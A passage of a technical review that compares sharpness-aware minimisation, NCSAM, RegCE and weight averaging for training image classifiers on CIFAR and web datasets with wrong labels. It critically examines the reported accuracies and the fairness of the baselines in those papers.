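SAM finds flatter minima than SGD when the labels are clean. Foret and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss in any direction at the end of training on CIFAR-10 as about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that SAM reached flatter minima than SGD at the same batch size, and that it had better test accuracy.

A flatter minimum does not always bring higher accuracy, though. SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than SGD with batches of 128, yet its test error was higher on CIFAR-10 (6.80% against 6.17%) and CIFAR-100 (28.31% against 25.06%). Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point out that the proof behind SAM first bounds the loss under random shifts of the weights and then replaces them with the worst shift, which only loosens the bound. When they trained with random shifts, test accuracy barely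 improved.

The linear model gives a clearer counterexample. 1-SAM lowers an example's margin by ρ‖**x**‖ whatever the weights are, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that per-example sharpness cannot be used to distinguish between minima of the training loss. 1-SAM still raised the linear model's peak accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong. Baek and colleagues found no correlation between flatness and test accuracy in this model. Training with a shared shift and a very large ρ ended with lower total curvature and lower accuracy than 1-SAM.

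Wrong labels give another reason to doubt that flat minima explain SAM's advantage. Test accuracy peaks long before the training loss converges, so the flatness of the final minimum explains little, if any, of SAM's higher accuracy at the best epoch. By the time the loss is close to zero, the network has fitted the wrong labels, even if the minimum is flat.

Sharpness could still matter earlier in training. If memorising a wrong label requires finely tuned weights, a shift of length ρ would undo the memorisation, so SAM could not reach a low loss by memorising. This would fit the sudden jump in accuracy between ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 at 60% noise. It is also compatible with the interventions, because a shift that changes only the Jacobian might steer the network away from sharp regions too. Measuring the curvature at the best epoch for SGD, 1-SAM and the two hybrids would help test this.

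## Sharpness-aware minimisation combined with augmentation and noise-robust methods

SAM's largest gains came where little else was preventing memorisation. Someone training on noisy data would normally use augmentation already, and perhaps a noise-robust method too, so SAM's practical value depends on how much it adds to these.

### SAM on top of ordinary augmentation

Mi, Shen and colleagues propose Sparse SAM, which shifts only some of the weights, in *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer* (2023). Their usual augmentation is crops, flips and Cutout, but they left out Cutout when they tested wrong labels. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with Sparse SAM shifting the half of the weights that have the largest average squared gradients:

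| Wrong labels | SGD | SAM | Sparse SAM | Errors removed by SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.95 | 77.74 | 77.18 | 15% |
| 10% | 71.08 | 74.50 | 74.32 | 12% |
| 20% | 64.54 | 69.46 | 68.91 | 14% |

SAM removed 10% of the errors on clean labels, also without Cutout, so most of its benefit here is not specific to label noise. The SAM runs also used twice the weight decay of the SGD runs (0.001 against 0.0005), which could account for part of the gain.

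The same paper reports results for all four combinations of SAM and Cutout on CIFAR-10, but only with clean labels. SAM raised accuracy from 95.36% to 96.30% without Cutout and from 96.07% to 96.83% with it. SAM therefore removed 20% of the errors without Cutout and 19% with it, so the two regularisers worked almost independently.

*Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) provides results with Cutout and wrong labels together, again for a ResNet-18 and with the same difference in weight decay. On CIFAR-10 with crops, flips and Cutout, the accuracies were:

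| Noise | SGD | SAM | Friendly SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.05 | 95.27 | 95.42 |
| 60% | 52.21 | 90.08 | 90.47 |
| 70% | 39.31 | 84.89 | 86.48 |
| 80% | 27.86 | 31.73 | 59.39 |

At 70% and 80% noise, SGD's accuracy is close to the share of correct labels, so these networks had probably memorised the wrong labels. Crops, flips and Cutout did not prevent this, and adding SAM to them raised accuracy by 38 points at 60% noise. At 80% noise, SAM nearly failed, probably because ρ was 0.1, twice the value Foret and colleagues used at that noise rate. Friendly SAM subtracts a running average of past gradients from the batch gradient before computing SAM's weight shift, which made training at 80% noise more stable.

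SAM's gain is much smaller when the SGD network keeps more of its accuracy. In *SAMPa* (2024), a ResNet-32 trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 reached 76.3% accuracy at 60% label noise, and SAM raised this to 83.8%. This gain of 7.5 points is a fifth of the one above. SAM removed 31% to 35% of the errors at 20%, 40% and 60% noise, compared with 2% on clean labels. In this experiment, SAM therefore helped mostly when labels were wrong, unlike in the CIFAR-100 test by Mi and colleagues.

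Luong and colleagues studied real labelling errors by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on Mini-WebVision, which contains web images from 50 classes, and testing it on clean ImageNet photographs. When training used crops and flips, accuracy was 65.0% with SGD, 67.5% with SAM and 70.8% with SANER, so SAM made about 7% fewer classification errors than SGD.

### Correcting SAM's shift for wrong labels

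Xu and Pang (2026), in *NCSAM*, argue that wrong labels distort SAM's shift. They split the batch gradient into a part from correctly labelled images, **g**_c, and a part from mislabelled ones, **g**_n. The shift is then

**ε** = ρ(**g**_c + **g**_n)/‖**g**_c + **g**_n‖.

If the two parts have equal length and point 120 degrees apart, their sum lies 60 degrees from **g**_c, so only half of the shift acts in the direction that most raises the loss on correct labels. Xu and Pang also say that label noise makes the shift too long or too short, but their formula divides by the norm, which fixes the length at ρ.

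Noise-compensated SAM (NCSAM) estimates the effect of wrong labels by temporarily changing the labels of some images. It selects each image with probability proportional to 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the gap between the image's two highest class scores, so it more often picks images on which the network is unsure. It then computes the gradient **g**\* on the relabelled images and adds s**g**\* to SAM's shift. The strength s starts near zero and rises to a fixed cap, because an untrained network cannot produce realistic mistakes.

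The paper's text defines the temporary label as the class with the second-highest score, but its formula defines it as the highest-scoring class other than the given label. Under the formula, a cat labelled "dog" that the network still recognises as a cat would get the temporary label "cat", so some of the simulated errors would be corrections.

Xu and Pang trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, the first 50 with SGD and the rest with NCSAM, using a weight decay of 0.001. The augmentation they describe is Cutout, with a 16-pixel square on half of the images. They took the SGD and SAM results from a 2024 paper on another SAM variant. The last column adds SAM results from Foret and colleagues, *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, *SAMPa* and Mi and colleagues:

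| Dataset and noise | SGD | SAM | NCSAM | SAM in other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.94 | 90.44 | 94.53 | 92.2 to 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 70.25 | 79.71 | 92.65 | 89.8 to 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 48.50 | 67.22 | 89.00 | 83.8 to 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 28.91 | 76.94 | 79.58 | 31.7 to 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 65.42 | 69.10 | 76.05 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.91 | 55.06 | 70.59 | – |
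| CIFAR-100, 60% | 31.46 | 35.59 | 58.01 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 12.32 | 9.82 | 39.02 | – |

NCSAM's 22-point lead over SAM on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise comes from a weak baseline. The borrowed SAM network did worse at 60% noise than at 80%, which suggests a poor setting. The best SAM results elsewhere are slightly above NCSAM's at 20%, 40% and 60% noise. The CIFAR-100 gain is more convincing, because at 20% noise SAM reached about 69% accuracy in two separate papers, while NCSAM reached 76%.

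Even there, the compensation may not be the cause, because NCSAM also starts with 50 epochs of SGD and the ablations do not include the same schedule followed by plain SAM. The ablations do show that performance depends on how the strength s changes. On CIFAR-100 at 20% noise, accuracy was 76.05% when s rose gradually and 53.57% when it was constant. However, the second figure matches the paper's SGD result on Tiny-ImageNet exactly, so it may be a copying error.

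The method also needs a rough estimate of the noise rate, since Xu and Pang usually set the share of simulated errors equal to it. On CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, a share of 40% worked better than 60% (61.8% against 59.7%).

Under instance-dependent noise, Xu and Pang compare NCSAM with specialised methods, whose results they take from an earlier paper. CC is a sample-selection method that works in two stages:

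| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | 40% | 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.80 | 78.95 | 60.76 | 58.01 | 45.69 | 35.08 |
| SAM | 90.09 | 76.02 | 49.19 | 68.74 | 54.30 | 35.3 |
| NCSAM | 94.07 | 89.78 | 68.91 | 76.35 | 71.89 | 60.69 |
| DivideMix | 93.33 | 95.07 | 85.50 | 79.04 | 76.08 | 46.72 |
| CC | 93.68 | 94.97 | 94.95 | 79.61 | 76.58 | 59.40 |

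NCSAM leads in two of the six settings, but on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise it is 26 points behind CC. The SAM baseline again looks weak, at 76.0% with 40% noise. Luong and colleagues measured 87.3% for SAM at its best epoch with 50% instance-dependent noise, although the two teams may have generated the noise differently.

The only network trained from scratch on real label noise was a VGG-19 on Animal-10N, a set of web photographs of easily confused animals. It scored 84.3% with NCSAM and 82.0% with SAM. NCSAM's accuracy depends on the cap on s, and ranged from 82.7% to 84.1% across three caps when averaged over the last five epochs. With ImageNet-pretrained networks, the gains over SAM were only 0.4 points on Food-101N and 0.5 on Clothing1M. Xu and Pang write that the improvement is larger on noisier datasets such as Clothing1M, but the gain there was smaller than the 2.3 points on Animal-10N.

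Their theory offers little support for the compensation. They prove that the loss on clean data is at most 1/(1 − α) times the worst nearby loss on the noisy training set, plus other terms, where α is the share of wrong labels. If the loss is the error rate, a classifier that gets every image right still has a loss of α on the noisy labels. Its bound is therefore at least α/(1 − α), which exceeds 100% once more than half the labels are wrong. The main term is also lowest for a network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, so the bound doesn't explain why avoiding memorisation helps.

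### SAM with early-learning regularisation

Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) found a much larger gain in a student project at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*. They first repeated part of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR work. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, the early-learning penalty raised accuracy from 61.8% to 71.1%. They then applied the penalty to product photographs from CDON, a Scandinavian online shop where outside sellers choose each product's category. CDON's developers estimate that 10% to 20% of products are in the wrong category.

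The team used 63,000 images from 63 categories, shrank them to 32 pixels square and held out a tenth for testing. They trained a ResNet-34, apparently from random weights, since they mention pretraining only as future work. After 150 epochs, early-learning regularisation reached 78.8% with SGD. With SAM it averaged 93.4% over four runs.

The test labels came from the same sellers, so these figures measure agreement with noisy labels. If 10% to 20% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that always gives the true category would agree with only 80% to 90% of them. A score of 93.4% is therefore suspiciously high. The selected categories may have had cleaner labels than the rest of the catalogue, or sellers may mislabel certain products so consistently that the network learned their mistakes. The random split could also have raised the score by putting near-identical photographs in both the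 training and test sets.

The design has other weaknesses. Galatolo and colleagues compared more than 400 combinations of settings by test accuracy and describe no separate validation set. They give the variance of the SAM result as 0.003 without a unit, so the standard deviation is 5.5 points if accuracy is a fraction, but only 0.05 points if it is a percentage. They report no accuracy for SAM with plain cross-entropy, so the 14.6 points could be SAM's ordinary gain on this dataset. The experiment shows that the two techniques can work together, but not that either strengthens the other.

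### SAM with bootstrapping and Co-teaching

Luong and colleagues combined SAM and SANER with two noise-robust methods on a ResNet-18, using crops and flips throughout. One was Co-teaching. The other was a form of bootstrapping that mixes each given label with the class the network currently predicts. The best accuracies under symmetric noise were:

| Dataset and noise | SAM | SAM, bootstrapping | SAM, Co-teaching | SANER | SANER, bootstrapping | SANER, Co-teaching |
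|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 93.05 | 93.35 | 92.86 | 94.08 | 94.49 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 88.82 | 89.57 | 86.89 | 90.60 | 90.98 | 88.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 69.68 | 70.81 | 72.46 | 72.90 | 73.27 | 73.89 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 61.17 | 64.08 | 61.35 | 66.34 | 66.81 | 64.26 |

Adding co-teaching to SAM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 1.9 points at 50% label noise. This is probably because co-teaching discards images, including some with correct labels, which hurts accuracy more when SAM already limits the damage from wrong labels.

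This comparison shows how much SANER adds to SAM, but it has no SGD runs, so it cannot show how much SAM adds to bootstrapping or Co-teaching. On CIFAR-100 at 50% noise, SANER gained 5.2 points over SAM without a noise-robust method, 2.7 with bootstrapping and 2.9 with Co-teaching. SANER removed 13% of SAM's remaining errors without a noise-robust method and about 8% with either one, so having fewer errors left to correct does not explain the smaller gains. In seven of the eight comparisons, SANER gained fewer points when combined with a noise-robust method.

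### The measured combinations

The table below lists one result for each combination of SAM with another protection. A dash marks a run that the source does not include.

| Other protection | Dataset and noise | SGD | SAM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | CIFAR-10, 30% | 52.48 | 69.47 (1-SAM) | Baek and colleagues |
| Crops and flips | CIFAR-100, 25% | 69.07 | 71.10 | Luong and colleagues |
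| Crops, flips and Cutout | CIFAR-10, 60% | 52.21 | 90.08 | *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* |
| Bootstrapping | CIFAR-100, 50% | – | 64.08 | Luong and colleagues |
| Co-teaching | CIFAR-100, 50% | – | 61.35 | Luong and colleagues |
| Early-learning regularisation | CDON, 10% to 20% (estimate) | 78.8 | 93.4 | Galatolo and colleagues |

The rows differ in network, noise rate and the epoch at which researchers measured accuracy, so the difference between two gains does not measure how SAM interacts with another technique. The table also has no row for Mixup, AutoAugment or generalised cross-entropy, the three techniques whose interaction with SAM would be most informative.

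### Where the gains should overlap

Without those runs, we can only infer from the methods' mechanisms how they would combine. SAM's benefit should overlap most with that of methods that limit the network's outputs. Baek and colleagues recovered about half of 1-SAM's gain with penalties that keep the last layer's weights and activations small. Logit clipping limits the outputs directly, so a network that uses it may already have much of the gain those penalties recovered.

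Generalised cross-entropy is a less obvious case. In the earlier two-class example with 80 correct and 20 wrong labels, suppose the network gives every image's true class a probability of 0.9. Combining the loss (q = 0.7) with 1-SAM in the linear model (C = 1) gives these pushes:

| Loss and optimiser | Push from correct labels | Push from wrong labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, SGD | 8.0 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
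| Cross-entropy, 1-SAM | 18.6 | 19.2 | 1.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, SGD | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, 1-SAM | 15.4 | 2.0 | 7.7 |

If the two techniques acted independently, the last ratio would be about 4.5, so here they reinforce each other. 1-SAM lowers the probability of each given label before computing the gradient, and generalised cross-entropy gives less weight to labels with low probabilities. The same effect would weaken learning from hard images with correct labels. At a probability of 0.1, such an image's contribution to the gradient falls from 0.18 to 0.10, which could slow training on CIFAR-100. The effect may be small in practice, because this kind of reweighting accounted for only a tenth of 1-SAM's gain in a ResNet.

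Augmentation and SAM act on different parts of training, so their benefits at the best epoch could largely add up, as they did for SAM and Cutout on clean CIFAR-10. Their benefits are more likely to overlap late in training, since both delay memorisation. When Pereira and colleagues combined crops, Mixup and AutoAugment at 80% noise, accuracy fell by only 4 points after its peak. SAM could recover at most those 4 points by preventing the fall, and any further gain would have to come from a higher peak.

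### Cost and matched computation

Luong and colleagues, Mi and colleagues and *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* all trained networks for 200 epochs with SGD and with SAM. SAM computes two gradients per step, so it used about twice as much computation as SGD. NCSAM needs a third gradient for the relabelled images, but it uses SGD for 50 epochs, so a full run could take up to 2.5 times the computation of SGD.

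To control for SAM's extra computation, it would be better to train a second network than to run SGD for twice as long, which would be unfair because the network would have more time to memorise wrong labels. In Liu and colleagues' ablation of early-learning regularisation, adding a second network at 80% noise gained 1.0 point without Mixup and weight averaging and 1.4 points with both. SAM's gain of about 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-100 with crops and flips is not much larger, although the dataset and noise rates differ.

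Faster variants of SAM offer limited savings. Sparse SAM still computes two gradients, and its fastest version cut the time per step on a vision transformer by 14%, from 4.10 to 3.53 seconds. SAMPa computes the two gradients in parallel, which can save time but not computation. Its accuracy with wrong labels was about the same as SAM's or slightly higher.

Koyun (2026), in *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning*, proposes MGO-SC, an optimiser that needs only one gradient per step. It modifies AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, by also tracking how consistently each weight's gradient keeps the same sign. Koyun assumes that contradictory labels make the sign flip, so MGO-SC takes larger steps for weights with consistent signs and smaller steps for the others, while keeping the average step size the same.

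For example, if one weight's gradient is positive 90% of the time and another's is positive 55% of the time, their average signs are 0.8 and 0.1. MGO-SC takes the square roots, 0.89 and 0.32, and divides each by their mean. The first weight's step grows by 48% and the second's shrinks by 48%.

Koyun trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with crops and flips, and chose the epoch on validation images. The test accuracies under symmetric noise were:

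| Optimiser | No noise | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 82.06 | 78.22 | 73.61 |
| MGO-SC | 82.87 | 78.96 | 74.97 |
| Adam | 83.03 | 79.52 | 76.00 |
| AdamW with generalised cross-entropy | 80.46 | 79.03 | 77.09 |
| SGD | 86.61 | 83.06 | 78.43 |

MGO-SC's 1.4-point gain over AdamW at 40% noise is statistically reliable, with eight runs of each. But MGO-SC removed 5% of AdamW's errors at that noise rate and about 5% on clean labels, so there is little sign that it specifically helps with wrong labels. Ordinary SGD was 3.5 points more accurate at 40% noise, and switching AdamW to generalised cross-entropy gained more than twice as much as MGO-SC.

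MGO-SC took 14.6 seconds per epoch, compared with 9.1 for AdamW. Koyun attributes most of the difference to optional logging and calls the rest marginal. Koyun did not test SAM. Even the SGD network reached only 86.6% on clean labels, well below the 95.2% that Luong and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. MGO-SC needs less computation than SAM, but these results give no reason to prefer it to SGD.

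## Ordinary regularisers set against specialised methods: the RegCE experiment

SAM doubles the computation in each training step, while other ordinary regularisers add much less. In *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined plain cross-entropy with three of these other regularisers: a sudden drop in the learning rate, a mix of weak and strong augmentation, and an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. They call the combination RegCE, for regularised cross-entropy. They conclude that many recent noise-robust algorithms are no better than several ordinary regularisers used together.

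### How each part limits memorisation

RegCE's learning rate starts at 0.1. When the training loss stops falling, it drops to 0.001, and a few epochs later it drops again, apparently by the same factor. To support this schedule, Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at constant learning rates on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise. The network fitted correct labels better than wrong ones at 0.1, but at 0.001 it fitted the wrong labels faster. This is likely because large steps keep disturbing the finely tuned weights needed to memorise one image, while every batch reinforces the patterns that many images share.

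The network still needs smaller steps to learn finer distinctions between classes, but smaller steps also let it memorise wrong labels. The second drop probably limits memorisation in much the same way as early stopping. At a learning rate of 0.00001 the weights hardly move, so the network spends only a few epochs at the rate where it memorises quickly. Kang and colleagues instead suggest that a sudden drop helps the network escape sharp minima. They measured lower sharpness and higher accuracy with a sudden drop than with a gradual decline, but this is only a correlation.

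In RegCE, each batch contains two augmented copies of 128 images. One copy has only crops and flips, and the other has stronger changes such as Cutout, greyscale, colour jitter and blur. The network overfitted with weak augmentation alone and learned slowly with strong augmentation alone. Processing two copies doubles the computation per epoch.

The third part, the EMA, does not affect training. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, write its update as

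averaged weights ← α × averaged weights + (1 − α) × current weights.

If a weight fluctuated independently at each step, averaging with α = 0.9 would cut the standard deviation of those fluctuations to 23% of the original. Successive SGD steps are not independent, so averages in practice use α much closer to 1.

The average probably helps more by cancelling the random movement from individual batches than by preserving early weights. Kang and colleagues credit the early weights, which the network learned mostly from correct labels, but these can be only part of the explanation. With the slowest average that Morales-Brotons and colleagues used, the influence of old weights fades over about 8,000 steps, or 20 epochs, and weights from 100 epochs earlier contribute less than 1%.

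### RegCE's scores

The strongest rival in Kang and colleagues' main comparison is CTRR, from *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022). It adds a term to cross-entropy that gives images similar internal representations if the network predicts the same class for them. These are some of the test accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% sym. | CIFAR-10, 80% sym. | CIFAR-10, 40% asym. | CIFAR-100, 40% sym. | CIFAR-100, 80% sym. | CIFAR-100, 40% asym. |
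|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 82.73 | 59.25 | 83.23 | 52.48 | 22.96 | 44.45 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.26 | 70.57 | 82.23 | 62.25 | 19.31 | 46.50 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 89.22 | 72.59 | 83.58 | 61.44 | 34.22 | 46.12 |
| CTRR | 92.16 | 83.66 | 89.00 | 65.32 | 43.69 | 54.47 |
| RegCE | 92.23 | 77.40 | 92.18 | 70.18 | 47.07 | 66.76 |

RegCE beat CTRR in nine of the ten CIFAR settings. It led by 3 to 12 points on CIFAR-100, but by less than 1 point on CIFAR-10 with 20%, 40% or 60% symmetric noise.

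At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, RegCE made 38% more errors than CTRR, although Kang and colleagues call the results comparable. RegCE may even have had the easier task because, as they describe the noise, a label selected for flipping can be assigned its true class again, which would leave only 72% of labels wrong. The CTRR paper's wording rules this out.

RegCE also did well on real labelling errors. On Animal-10N, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached 88.3% with RegCE, 86.7% with CTRR and 83.2% with cross-entropy. On Clothing1M, RegCE led CTRR by 1 point, but those networks started from ImageNet weights.

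### The eight combinations

Kang and colleagues tested every combination of the three regularisers on CIFAR-100 at 80% symmetric noise:

| Regularisers | Accuracy | Gain | Sum of separate gains | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 31.76 | – | – | – |
| Learning-rate drop | 41.15 | 9.39 | – | – |
| Augmentation | 36.82 | 5.06 | – | – |
| EMA | 40.02 | 8.26 | – | – |
| Drop and augmentation | 45.05 | 13.29 | 14.45 | −1.16 |
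| Drop and EMA | 44.14 | 12.38 | 17.65 | −5.27 |
| Augmentation and EMA | 43.09 | 11.33 | 13.32 | −1.99 |
| All three | 47.82 | 16.06 | 22.71 | −6.65 |

Together the regularisers gained 16.06 points, about 70% of the sum of their separate gains. The accuracy ceiling explains some of the shortfall. If each regulariser had removed the same share of errors in combination as it did alone, accuracy would have reached 52.1%, a gain of 20.3 points. The remaining shortfall of about 4 points suggests that their effects partly overlap.

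Most of the overlap is between the learning-rate drop and the EMA. The EMA added 8.3 points on its own, but only 2.8 to a network that already had the learning-rate drop and augmentation. In the same comparison, the drop's contribution fell from 9.4 to 4.7 points, while augmentation's fell only from 5.1 to 3.7.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues suggest that smaller steps and averaging the weights both reduce the weights' random movement, so an average can replace the last phase of learning-rate decay. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, they found that an EMA gave no improvement when the learning rate fell in steps. Once the rate is very low, the weights hardly change and the average becomes almost identical to them.

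Small differences in the ablation are unreliable. Each figure is an average over three sets of noisy labels, but the table gives no standard deviations, and RegCE scored 47.07% in the main comparison at the same noise rate. It is also unclear what "no augmentation" means. Pereira and colleagues' network without any augmentation peaked at 8.3% in this setting, far below the 31.76% in the ablation, so Kang and colleagues probably kept crops and flips in every run. If so, the augmentation gain measures only the effect of adding strongly augmented copies.

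### Were the baselines fair?

Kang and colleagues copied the rival methods' scores in their main comparison from the CTRR paper instead of training those methods themselves. That paper used a PreAct ResNet-18, a slightly different version of the network, and an initial learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.1. It applied only crops and flips to the images for the cross-entropy loss, but used strong augmentation for CTRR's additional term.

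On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, the copied cross-entropy score is 22.96%, while Kang and colleagues' own network reached 31.76% without any of the three regularisers. This 8.8-point difference is about a third of RegCE's lead over cross-entropy. The basic training settings alone were therefore enough to beat the copied scores of six of the eight noise-robust methods.

The copied baselines look weak at lower noise rates too. Luong and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with SGD, crops and flips, reached 69.1% on CIFAR-100 with 25% of labels wrong. At only 20% noise, the copied scores are 60.6% for cross-entropy and 70.1% for CTRR. The CTRR paper reports 73.2% for cross-entropy with clean labels, which is lower than the 74.8% RegCE scored with a nominal 20% of labels wrong.

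The CTRR paper reports each method's best test accuracy, whereas Kang and colleagues do not say which epoch they used. If they used the last epoch, the table understates RegCE's lead.

Robust losses also need suitable settings. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that even slightly wrong settings can significantly reduce their accuracy. This could explain why generalised cross-entropy did worse than plain cross-entropy in the copied results for CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, whereas Liu and colleagues listed it as 11 points better.

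A fair test would train each loss with RegCE's schedule, augmentation and EMA. Kang and colleagues did not do this, so their comparison shows that plain cross-entropy with good training can beat specialised losses with weaker training, but not whether a specialised loss would add much to good training.

### Gains from specialised losses

The CTRR paper includes a better-controlled test, which compares two versions of CTRR's additional term. The simpler version mostly pulls together images whose representations are still far apart, and late in training many of these pairs have different true classes. The final version pulls harder on pairs that are already similar. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54.8% with the simpler term and 83.7% with the final one. Both versions used the same strong augmentation, so it cannot explain the 29-point gap.

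The same paper also combined CTRR with generalised cross-entropy, but Kang and colleagues left this combination out of their comparison. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, the accuracies were:

| Noise | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | CTRR | CTRR with generalised cross-entropy | RegCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.51 | 91.22 | 93.05 | 93.94 | 93.77 |
| 40% | 82.73 | 89.26 | 92.16 | 93.06 | 92.23 |
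| 60% | 76.26 | 85.76 | 87.34 | 92.79 | 87.51 |
| 80% | 59.25 | 70.57 | 83.66 | 90.25 | 77.40 |

The combined method beat RegCE at every noise rate, by 13 points at 80% noise. At that rate, switching to generalised cross-entropy removed 28% of the errors made by plain training and 40% of those made by CTRR. At 20% noise, it removed 24% and 13% respectively. A robust loss can therefore still help alongside strong augmentation and another specialised technique, especially when most labels are wrong.

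RegCE's 77.4% at 80% noise is close to what other ordinary regularisers achieved on CIFAR-10. Foret and colleagues reached 77.9% with SAM, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues reached 76.0% with Mixup and dropout at the best epoch. DivideMix, ELR+ and CTRR with generalised cross-entropy all exceeded 90%. These three use the network's own predictions to decide which labels or pairs of images to rely on, which may be necessary when so few labels are correct. But DivideMix and ELR+ also include Mixup, so their lead does not come from specialised components alone.

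### Adding semi-supervised learning

Kang and colleagues also used RegCE as the first stage of a semi-supervised method. After 100 epochs, the network predicts the class of two augmented copies of each image. The method keeps the image's given label if both predictions match it, and otherwise treats the image as unlabelled. Training then continues for 200 epochs with MixMatch, which DivideMix also uses.

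The table compares the two versions of RegCE with DivideMix and PES, a method that stops training different layers at different times. Kang and colleagues copied the DivideMix and PES results from the PES paper. The last column adds the results of Nishi and colleagues for DivideMix with a weak warm-up and strong augmentation afterwards:

| Dataset and noise | RegCE | RegCE, semi-supervised | DivideMix, copied | PES, semi-supervised | DivideMix, strong augmentation |
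|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 93.8 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | – | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 77.4 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 74.8 | 80.5 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | – | 77.3 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 47.1 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 61.6 | 66.4 |

At 80% noise, the semi-supervised stage added 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is larger than the 16 points from all three regularisers combined. These results are strong evidence that specialised components can add substantially to accuracy.

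Separating the labels accounts for only part of the gain, because MixMatch also includes Mixup and the semi-supervised runs lasted 100 epochs longer. In the copied results for CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, Mixup alone raised the accuracy of plain cross-entropy from 22.3% to 34.1%. Running RegCE with Mixup but without semi-supervised learning would show how much of the 19-point gain comes from Mixup.

Weaker augmentation in the copied DivideMix baseline could account for most of RegCE's apparent advantage. At 80% noise on CIFAR-100, semi-supervised RegCE beat the copied result by 10 points but only matched DivideMix with strong augmentation (last column). Across the six settings, semi-supervised RegCE and strongly augmented DivideMix never differed by more than 1 point. Nishi and colleagues' figures come from the best epoch of single runs, so they may be slightly high.

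On the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, Kang and colleagues report only the semi-supervised version of RegCE, with a ResNet-34. It reached 94.8% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, compared with 93.2% for the next-best method, SOP+, and 92.6% for DivideMix. On the other four CIFAR-10N label sets it scored between 96.4% and 96.7%. On CIFAR-100N it scored 74.3%, compared with 71.1% for DivideMix. Without results for RegCE alone, these scores do not isolate what the ordinary regularisers achieve on human labelling errors.

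### Weight averaging under human label noise

Morales-Brotons and colleagues provide part of that missing evidence. They used plain cross-entropy and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, then compared the SGD network with an EMA of its weights. They chose the EMA's stopping epoch on held-out images and retrained on the full training set. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Dataset | Network | SGD | EMA | Errors removed |
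|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | ResNet-18 | 95.25 | 95.62 | 8% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | ResNet-18 | 77.63 | 78.55 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | ResNet-34 | 78.09 | 86.71 | 39% |
| CIFAR-100N | ResNet-34 | 55.47 | 65.15 | 22% |

The EMA helped far more with wrong labels than with clean ones. On CIFAR-100N it beat both Co-teaching (60.3%) and single-network early-learning regularisation (58.9%), although those scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard rather than the same training recipe. DivideMix was still 6 points more accurate than the EMA on both datasets.

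The EMA had also memorised fewer wrong labels than the SGD network by the time each had learned the same share of correct ones. On CIFAR-100N, the EMA had fitted 28.8% of the wrong labels when it reached 90% of the correct ones. The SGD network took 43 epochs longer to fit 90% of the correct labels, and by then it had fitted 68.2% of the wrong ones.

This advantage disappeared by the end of training. The EMA's accuracy on CIFAR-100N peaked at about epoch 100, when the learning rate was still around 0.4, and then fell to 55.5%, the same as SGD's. To find out why, Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained another network on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise and held the learning rate constant from the best epoch onward. Accuracy did not fall as training continued, so the decline comes from the falling learning rate rather than the extra epochs.

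This finding supports Kang and colleagues' use of a high initial learning rate, but it also shows a risk in their schedule. Lowering the learning rate helps the network learn finer distinctions but also makes memorisation easier, so the benefit depends on what happens afterwards. Averaging the weights at a high learning rate avoids some of this conflict, because it reduces their random movement without making the steps smaller.

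### Sample selection with tuned weight decay

Weight decay can also change how much a specialised method appears to help. Memorising individual labels tends to require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. If one method is trained with a better weight decay setting than another, the comparison partly measures the effect of weight decay.

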